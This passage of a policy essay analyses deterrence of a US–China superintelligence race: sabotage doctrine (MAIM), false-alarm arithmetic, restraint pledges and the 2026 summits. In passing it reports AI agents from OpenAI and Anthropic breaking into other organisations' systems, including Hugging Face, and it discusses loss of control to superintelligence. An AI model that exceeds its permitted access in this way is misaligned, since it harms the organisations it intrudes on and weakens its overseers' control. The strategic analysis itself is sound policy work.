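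Another obstacle is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before any rival clearly understood what had happened. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. That would be too fast for intelligence services to report the breakthrough and for governments to decide how to respond.

Frontier AI development is also spread across at least a dozen American laboratories and several more in allied countries, and many of these have more than one site. Arnold thinks China has the easier job, because Western laboratories protect their secrets poorly while China's political system makes foreign spying difficult. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, which anyone can then examine.

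Finally, espionage can cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Spies sent to find out how far a rival has come may also steal what their own state needs to catch up, and the rival cannot tell which was the purpose. A state that expects sabotage will try to look less advanced than it is.

Some of these obstacles are more serious than others. The largest training runs need huge data centres, and outside researchers have already located many of them, so the number of laboratories matters less for those runs than Arnold suggests. American companies also disclose much about their work, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. A Chinese analyst could read about Anthropic's accelerating research in its share prospectus on the same day as an American investor. But neither data centres nor company disclosures would reveal an algorithm that a few people keep to themselves.

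These obstacles lead to both false alarms and missed threats. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is rushing towards superintelligence. The opposite mistake would be to overlook a powerful new model design.

### How often an alarm is right

Even an intelligence service with a good record would raise many false alarms, because real crossings would be rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival crosses the line in any three-month period. The service raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the periods with a crossing and in 10 per cent of those without one. In 1,000 such periods it would produce these results:

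| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No crossing | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32 per cent) are correct, so a government that had promised to respond automatically would attack an innocent rival about twice as often as a guilty one. In a year when the rival never crossed the line, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34 per cent. If both countries ran systems like this and both were innocent, the chance that at least one of them would get a false alarm would be 57 per cent.

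An automatic response is therefore much less appealing. Schelling recommended leaving as little as possible to judgment, since a threat that nobody can call off is easier to believe. This is good advice when both sides can see clearly whether the line has been crossed. But when two out of three alarms are false, staying within the limit protects a state much less from attack, and a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has less reason to comply.

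If a second source with the same error rates also reports a crossing, the chance that the crossing is real rises to 81 per cent, provided the two sources are independent. But a government that insists on two alarms will lose time and miss 19 per cent of real crossings instead of 10.

Whether a government should attack on a given alarm depends on what it stands to lose. Let q be the probability that the rival has crossed the line, L the loss that a successful attack on a guilty rival would prevent, and W the damage from attacking an innocent one. An attack looks worthwhile when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × W, or when

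L / W > (1 − q) / q

| What the government knows | Chance of a crossing | L must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| Its service has raised no alarm | 0.6% | 171 × W |
| It has not looked | 5% | 19 × W |
| One alarm | 32% | 2.1 × W |
| Two independent alarms | 81% | 0.23 × W |

Leaders who believe that a rival's superintelligence would mean permanent subjugation may think L is more than 19 times W. They would then want to attack before anybody had raised an alarm. The belief that everything is at stake makes MAIM's forecast plausible, but it also makes an early strike tempting. Leaders who think an attack might lead to nuclear war would put W close to L, and a single alarm would not be enough to make them attack. The inequality also assumes that the attack works. If an attack succeeded only half the time, L would have to be at least twice as large to justify attacking.

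Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it thinks its rival is close to succeeding, and so decides to attack first. This fear is most compelling when the first strike disarms the victim, but a victim whose data centre is sabotaged keeps its missiles and hackers and can still sabotage the attacker's projects. A more pressing reason to strike early is that the rival's project may soon be finished or too well protected to reach.

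### Stopping a project or slowing it

The remaining conditions concern the threat and how the other side would react to it. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project, because developers keep earlier versions of a model and can restart from the last good one. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also cites tabletop exercises in which players acting as the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. If sabotage reduces each country's speed by a quarter, a project that would have taken two years takes 32 months, but neither country gains on the other.

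A few exercises are thin evidence about real governments. Still, MIRI's argument has a simple basis, which RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also set out in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its own programme gives up roughly what it would lose to an attack, so it risks little by carrying on and hoping that the attack fails. In the earlier example with a gain of 90, a violator that would lose only the 5 it has spent is deterred only if its chance of failure exceeds 95 per cent.

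A threat of wider punishment would increase the risks for both the violator and the enforcer. A government that attacked a rival's power stations or military bases over a training run might start a war, so the rival may doubt that it would dare.

The RAND researchers also question whether either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in February 2026. He argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He also argued that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack.

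Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more vulnerable than this. Frontier projects need enormous data centres that developers cannot easily put underground, and the supply chains for AI chips are fragile. The two sides seem to have different aims in mind. A state could probably interrupt one project by attacking a few sites, but keeping a rival from starting again would require much more. Suppose a country had 5 million H100-equivalents and an attack destroyed 90 per cent of them. If the remaining 500,000 could work together at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months.

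### Hendrycks and Khoja's replies

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. But a country whose power grid has failed knows that somebody has harmed it, whereas a secret research programme causes no visible harm until it is too late. And although a court can decide what is reasonable when two people disagree, no court could settle such a dispute between the United States and China.

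Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about speed by saying that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly a government can act. In the earlier example of periodic inspections, the response came on day 105 in the worst case. That would be about 75 days before the end of a six-month recursion, but about two weeks too late for one that took three months. They add that states could use better transparency to enforce an earlier line, which would help if they had that transparency in time.

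They answer MIRI's charge of circularity by arguing that cooperation can grow out of deterrence. States will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage provides one. This could work if ordinary espionage detects enough violations to make the first threat credible. In the example where the violator gains 10 or loses 30, the probability of detection multiplied by the probability of response must exceed 0.25. A state that detects 30 per cent of violations would have to respond to more than 83 per cent of those it detects. If this threat won inspections that raised detection to 60 per cent, responding to 42 per cent would be enough. The circularity could therefore be avoided, but only if the government making the first threat detects few violations and is still ready to respond to almost all of them.

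Several critics compared MAIM unfavourably with Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could answer a nuclear attack in kind. Peter Wildeford and Delaney, for example, doubted that a state could reliably retaliate or identify who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither, because a state acts when a project threatens it, and the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody learns who was responsible. This is true when sabotage is meant only to stop the project. But they also say that early attacks can warn a rival that it has gone too far. The rival must know who sent such a warning, and a developer whose training run fails mysteriously may blame its own engineers.

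Their reply about escalation is stronger. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards war in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. The table above supports them, since it shows that a government with enough to lose would attack on suspicion alone. A doctrine's effect on this danger depends largely on how much discretion it leaves. Requiring the government to wait for a specified event might reduce the danger, while committing it to act on a doubtful alarm would increase it.

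Hendrycks and Khoja also defend a more modest version of MAIM, in which the threat need not stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence. If the threat were tied to especially risky methods, the rival might choose safer ones. Protecting a project against attack would also take money and time away from research, and a rival that protected its project while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This version is easier to believe than the claim that no state would dare to race. But once the project was protected, the threat of sabotage would deter the rival less, and the project would be harder to observe.

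The RAND researchers called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. They expect governments to come round to this view, as they came to accept MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted MAD after they had seen nuclear weapons destroy two cities, and a company training a model that it plans to sell does not look much like an aggressor. Wildeford also warns, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that countries understand the rules much less clearly than they did in the Cold War.

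### A race without a second strike

A state considering a nuclear attack during the Cold War had to expect a "second strike" from its target's surviving weapons. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the loser of an AI race has no comparable way to retaliate, and that fear of disaster will therefore not restrain the race.

In his model, two states decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. Let V be the value of a system that works as intended, π the probability that it does, D the loss to each state if it does not, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first can expect

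π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

and the other state can expect

−(1 − π) × D

A disaster hurts both states equally, so the term with D appears in both lines and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference, π × V − I, is the advantage of going first. The severity of the disaster therefore does not affect the choice between leading and following.

If π = 0.8, D = 20, I = 1 and V = 5, the leader's expected payoff is 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 and the follower's is −4. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. With the other values fixed, a state prefers leading to following whenever V is above 1.25, but leading has a positive expected value only when V is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the upper threshold rises to 26.25 and the lower one stays at 1.25, so a worse disaster makes the region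 larger.

In Tan's version of the nuclear stand-off, a state that waits survives, with an expected payoff of roughly zero. If V now stands for the value of a successful first strike and π for its chance of success, the same figures imply that a state should attack only if V exceeds 6.25. That threshold rises to 26.25 when D is 100. Greater destruction deters a nuclear attack because a state can avoid the destruction by waiting, which Tan assumes is not possible in the AI race.

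Matters can get worse if each state believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If each thinks its own has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, each sees an extra benefit of 0.1 × D in going first. With D = 20, this benefit is 2, which is more than the whole cost of deployment. A state would therefore deploy even a system with no economic value to keep its rival from deploying one it believes is more dangerous.

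The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if a state waits. In the first example, if the chance of this is x, waiting is worth −4x and deploying is worth −1, so the state should wait whenever x is below 25 per cent. Tan defends the assumption by saying that he models a race already under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find it implausible that a rival is certain to race, and point out that a state's own conduct affects whether the rival does.

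Models of an earlier stage, when states are still choosing whether to race, give more hopeful results. Tan reports that in a 2025 RAND model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and calculates the costs at which a moratorium would be in their interest.

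Tan's model does not include sabotage either, so it does not test MAIM directly. A small addition to the model shows how reliable sabotage would have to be. Suppose a state that waits can stop its rival's deployment with probability s, at no cost to itself. In the first example, waiting is then worth −4 × (1 − s). Deploying is still worth −1, because the possible gain and the possible disaster cancel out, leaving only the cost of deployment. Waiting is therefore better if s is above 75 per cent. Reliable sabotage could give states some of the reason to wait that the second strike gave them in the Cold War, but sabotage that usually fails would not. Any risk of war from the attack would raise this threshold.

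The assumption that the winner takes everything may also be wrong. Delaney notes that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon, leaving dozens for retaliation. Those weapons would make it dangerous for a state to use its AI to subjugate a nuclear power, though they might not stop it from deploying the AI. A state would find it easier to wait if it could survive losing the race.

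Tan suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the winner's gains. In the first example, a share of about 44 per cent would stop either state from deploying until doing so was in their joint interest. This promise has the same credibility problem, because the winner would have to keep it after becoming too powerful for anyone to compel.

He also warns that verification can backfire late in a race. As long as inspectors confirm that a rival is years from finishing, a state has time to be careful. If they report that the rival is about to finish, the state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system. Under MAIM, it would also have the option to attack. The inspections that MAIM's supporters hope to secure could therefore reduce tension early in a race but set off a crisis near the end.

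### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr thinks that MAIM turns the logic of the Cold War upside down. MAD kept the peace because neither superpower could hope to win by striking first, whereas MAIM asks both to stay ready for a first strike. He proposes an alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", with four elements:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons.
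- Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress and about accidents and misuse.
- The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
- It would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to damage, for instance by spreading out and protecting data centres and improving cybersecurity.

Mazarr gives most weight to the last element. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller develop a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want to deter conflict over AI by making the AI industry more resilient.

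The proposal depends on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. No single advance would then let one country dominate the others, and there would be no moment when an attack made sense. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this but does not settle it. Anthropic's research sped up about twofold rather than a hundredfold, but the company had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened, so even gradual change can go unrecognised for a while.

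If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, his strategy could make things worse. Dispersed and well-protected data centres are hard for a rival to attack, but they would also protect a reckless project that other countries had good reason to stop. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid some kinds of protection. But companies have their own reasons to increase security. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026 after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A laboratory that contains its agents and prevents theft will usually also be harder for foreign intelligence to monitor.

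Mazarr concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for a promise not to attack to be enough. In a crisis, either could break that promise within hours. Resilience would make the promise easier to believe, because a state that expects its attack to fail gives up little by keeping its word.

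## Pledges of restraint and the US–China talks of 2026

Mazarr wants rival states to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. A state that is behind also worries about what the leader will do once its project succeeds. Patell and Guest ask how the leading state could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, a policy they call "restraint". Restraint would mainly protect the leader, because a rival that expects to be destroyed may attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

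Patell and Guest write that the United States might obtain AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before other countries do. They are unsure whether this would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way against every rival indefinitely, but foreign governments may fear that outcome anyway. Their paper concerns how a state would use such AI and does not cover promises not to build it, so its results need some adjustment before they apply to limits on training.

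### The tying-hands game

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model of tied hands to a leader and a rival. The leader is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from crushing the rival, or aggressive, in which case it does. Only the leader knows which it is. The game has three steps:

1. The leader promises restraint and accepts a penalty, m, that it will suffer if it breaks the promise.
2. The rival sees the size of the penalty and decides whether to attack before the leader's AI is ready. A war costs each side c.
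3. If the rival has not attacked, the leader obtains its decisive advantage and either uses it against the rival or keeps its promise.

Let V be an aggressive leader's gain from dominance and B the rival's loss, which is greater than c. The payoffs are then:

| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | −c | −c | −c |
| The leader breaks its promise | −m | V − m | −B |
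| The leader keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solution works backward from the last step, where the leader keeps or breaks its promise. A restrained leader keeps it whatever the penalty. An aggressive one keeps it only if the penalty m is at least as large as V, because breaking it yields V − m and keeping it yields zero. When the penalty is that large, the rival can expect restraint from both types and has no reason to attack. Both types prefer to make the promise, because without it the rival would expect the worst and attack.

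Suppose V is 90, c is 20 and B is 100. With a penalty of 100, an aggressive leader would lose 10 by breaking its promise, so it would keep the promise. With a penalty of 30, it would gain 60 by breaking it.

The rival can't infer the leader's intentions from the promise, because both types of leader make it. The promise works only by changing what an aggressive leader would do. Patell and Guest prove that no penalty can separate the two types in this game. If a promise persuaded the rival not to attack, an aggressive leader would make it too, because at worst the leader would keep its word and end up at zero, which is better than losing 20 in a war.

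They find one exception. An aggressive leader may consider leaving its advantage unused worse than war, because the rival could later build powerful AI of its own. If so, and if the penalty is at least V + c (110 in the example), it would rather fight now than make the promise, so only a restrained leader would make it. But the aggressive leader would then reveal itself by starting the war that the promise was supposed to prevent.

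Spending money in advance does not distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one either. In the example, a restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 110, because it would gain dominance as well as avoid the war. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore be far too large for the restrained one. A deposit that the leader gets back by keeping its promise can work, but only if it is at least V.

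### Power shift and type shift

A penalty that looks large today may be small by the time the leading country is tempted to break its promise. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. If powerful AI made a country's economy ten times larger, a deposit that had been worth 2 per cent of the economy would be worth only 0.2 per cent. Damage to the country's reputation could matter less too. If American voters seemed to benefit, they might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the offender, but a dominant state might no longer need to deal with them on equal terms.

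The type-shift problem is that a restrained leader may become aggressive. An election can bring in new people, and the prospect of dominance can change those already in office. Suppose that the probability of such a change is p. A rival that holds back then expects to lose p × B, while attacking costs it c, so it holds back only if

p ≤ c / B

In the example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the leader will turn aggressive.

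This calculation assumes that a leader who turns aggressive will break the promise. Under Patell and Guest's earlier condition, such a leader will break it only if the gain exceeds the penalty. If the penalty is 100 and the new leaders value dominance at 90, they will still keep the promise. A change of government is therefore dangerous when the new leaders want dominance more than their predecessors expected anyone to, or when the power shift has already eroded the penalty. A state that wants its promise to survive elections has to make the penalty large enough to deter the most aggressive successor its rivals can plausibly imagine.

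### When the rival is unsure

So far we have assumed the rival is certain that the leader will obtain a decisive advantage. A real government would doubt this, and Patell and Guest think such doubt makes restraint much easier to demonstrate. The rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy others.

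Suppose the rival gives each of these a probability of 70 per cent, assuming the ones before it are true. It then puts its chance of being destroyed at 34 per cent, above the 20 per cent at which it attacks. If the United States could lower the last probability from 70 to 40 per cent, the overall chance would fall to just under 20 per cent, and the rival would hold back. Weak signals can therefore prevent a war if the rival is close to undecided. The promise might not need to last forever, since the rival may expect to catch up.

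Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures for this purpose. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, require its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and give Congress more say over military action. Their effect would depend on the details. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations expected to last more than a week, but a first strike using advanced AI could be over sooner. It might also fall outside the bill's definition because it involved no members of the armed forces.

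Some of these measures could alarm the rival instead. If the Pentagon tightened its oversight of secret AI weapons, foreign governments might conclude that such weapons were coming.

### Making a broken promise impossible

A state could also try to remove its own ability to break the promise, so that the size of the penalty would no longer matter. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build models that lack the skills to design devastating weapons, or that refuse to design them no matter who asks.

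Nobody can yet give such a guarantee. Users still find ways to make models do things their developers tried to prevent. A rival would have to verify both that the models it knew about were harmless and that the United States had no others. Even a harmless model might help scientists invent something the military could use, or help build a successor without the restrictions.

More speculatively, Patell and Guest consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an attack. Each side would have a motive to fool the sensors that detect the attack. A weapon with a simpler restriction, such as a missile that switches itself off in another country's airspace, would be harder to fool because it only has to detect its own location. But a rival would still worry about the rest of the arsenal.

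The most practical precedent for pledges of restraint is the automatic penalty in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Under this "snapback", governments have to act to stop the punishment rather than to start it. The drawback is that a false accusation also triggers the penalty unless governments act to stop it.

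### What carries over to training

The tying-hands condition applies almost unchanged to a limit on training. A state will keep to the limit if the penalty for exceeding it is larger than the gain. Signing the agreement does not show that a state intends to comply, because one planning a secret training run may value its rivals' trust more than an honest state does, and so would gladly attend summits and sign declarations.

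The power-shift problem is less severe while a forbidden training run is under way, but it returns in full once the run is finished. A state that has only started the run doesn't yet have the dominant system and is still vulnerable to sanctions or sabotage. Penalties that take effect during the run can therefore deter the state even if they would be useless afterwards.

It may also be easier to notice when a government decides to exceed a training limit than when it decides to misuse a model it already has. Exceeding the limit requires gathering chips and running them for weeks, while misuse may give no sign until the government attacks. This advantage depends on monitoring, so a hidden data centre would remove it.

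A training limit can itself act as a foreclosure guarantee, since a state can't misuse a model it never trained. The limit also avoids the difficult task of making a highly capable model refuse its owner. But it leaves the dangers of existing models in place and rules out the benefits of the new one, so a leading state may prefer to promise good behaviour instead.

Automatic penalties might work better against illegal training runs than against war. A treaty could suspend chip sales to a state accused of an illegal run unless the other members voted to continue them. The penalty would no longer depend on members' willingness to act, and a few weeks without new chips would do limited damage if the accusation proved false.

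Patell and Guest also describe a form of escrow suited to computing. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips would be valuable for as long as training needs them, and the United States would not need to take them back after a fixed period. However, President Trump announced on 20 November that he would penalise American companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

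### What companies promised in September

Companies also made promises of restraint. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither promise limited training. Embedded evaluators could see more than a company chooses to publish, but they would do more to raise the chance of noticing a problem than the chance that the company would stop.

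The White House accord of 29 September was voluntary, so breaking it would at most damage a company's reputation. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, which suggests that the damage can be small.

By comparison, Anthropic made a real sacrifice in November when it decided to delay its next model by at least six weeks. Patell and Guest's result on sunk costs is still a reason for caution. A company that intended to resume racing might accept a short delay to calm regulators and critics, so the delay is better evidence that Anthropic will hold back for six weeks than that it would do so for a year.

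Some industry leaders have expressed alarm without promising anything. Alexandr Wang, who helped propose MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November about the danger of losing control of superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his view that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He urged researchers to leave the "default path". In response, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such statements may help build support for a limit, but they do not penalise anyone who continues development.

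### The September summit

Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in late September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's version of the agreed terms. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". The two versions are almost identical in substance, and neither contains a limit on training.

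The next day, Trump ruled out a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He estimated the American lead at a year or more, perhaps as much as two, and said that a country in the lead does not "open it up".

Trump's reasoning matches what Daley expected of a country that thinks its lead will last. If time horizons double every four months, a lead of 12 to 18 months means the leader's models can handle tasks 8 to 23 times as long as the follower's can. Claiming a large lead also makes it harder to reassure China. If China's government believed him, it would be more confident that the United States was on course for a decisive advantage, and doubt about that is one of the things that make restraint easier to demonstrate.

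In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, accepted that the United States was ahead but said China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allowed.

### Which incidents count

The agreement left the purpose of the incident channel unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had specified which incidents were serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. The experts whom VOA interviewed offered different answers:

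- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected an alert when an AI agent broke into websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She thought that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

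Triolo's threshold is much lower than Chan's. OpenAI's agents would have met it in July when they broke into Hugging Face, an American company, though they probably did not do the kind of harm Chan described.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. If Washington depended on California's 15-day rule, its warning could reach Beijing two weeks after an attack began. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would be slow when an attack is spreading.

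A working channel could prevent some of the mistakes that make sabotage dangerous. In the earlier example of an intelligence service watching a rival, only 45 of 140 alarms were correct. If an innocent rival could clear up half of the 95 false alarms by explaining what had happened, the share of correct alarms among the remaining ones would rise from 32 to 49 per cent. But if a guilty rival could get half of the true alarms dismissed in the same way, the share would stay at 32 per cent. The channel is therefore more useful if explanations come with evidence that the other side can check.

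### Before the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what he wanted from the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would help prepare for a limit on capabilities, because two countries that test AI models differently could disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The joint measurements of 1988 helped prepare for the cap on nuclear tests in much the same way. But exchanging methods does not commit either country to act on the test results.

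Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

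These restrictions probably constrain Chinese AI training more than anything in the dialogue does. But they are not a declared limit, because China cannot avoid them by keeping its models below a certain size or capability. They restrict only one side, and Bessent defends the American lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing may see them as an attempt to secure the advantage that Patell and Guest want the United States to promise not to abuse.

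### What the two presidents agreed in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and later to a "major military operation". The first commitment would be much broader, since armed forces make many small decisions for every major operation.

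VOA observed that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. The official Chinese news agency used more general wording, reporting that Xi urged both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese government could therefore endorse that principle and still reject Bessent's account of how it applies to armed forces.

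Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, a breach would be hard to recognise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments also have to decide how much human involvement the agreement requires. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision, but may have no real chance to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless the two countries defined which decisions humans must make. Neither side has announced a penalty for breaking the agreement.

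Patell and Guest study this kind of promise, which concerns how a state will use AI. By their standard it is close to "cheap talk", a statement the speaker loses nothing by making. It may still have some value. They argue that repeated meetings give each government evidence about the other's priorities, and that regular contact helps with the type-shift problem because a leader can renew its assurances as circumstances change. Negotiators also need people and procedures in place before they can work out a stronger agreement.

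The Chinese account of the meeting included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship. If officials held the November exchange separately from the summit, neither government seems to have publicised it.

On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ, he said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super". This was a marked change from September, when he refused to slow AI development, but he did not explain what the guardrails would restrict, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. By early December neither government had announced a limit on the size of a training run or on a model's abilities.

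The next opportunity is a meeting between the two presidents at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Daley's proposed duty to announce large training runs would let both countries continue at full speed, so it would not conflict with Trump's refusal to slow down. But it would require him to show a competitor some of what American companies are doing, which he said in September he didn't want to do.
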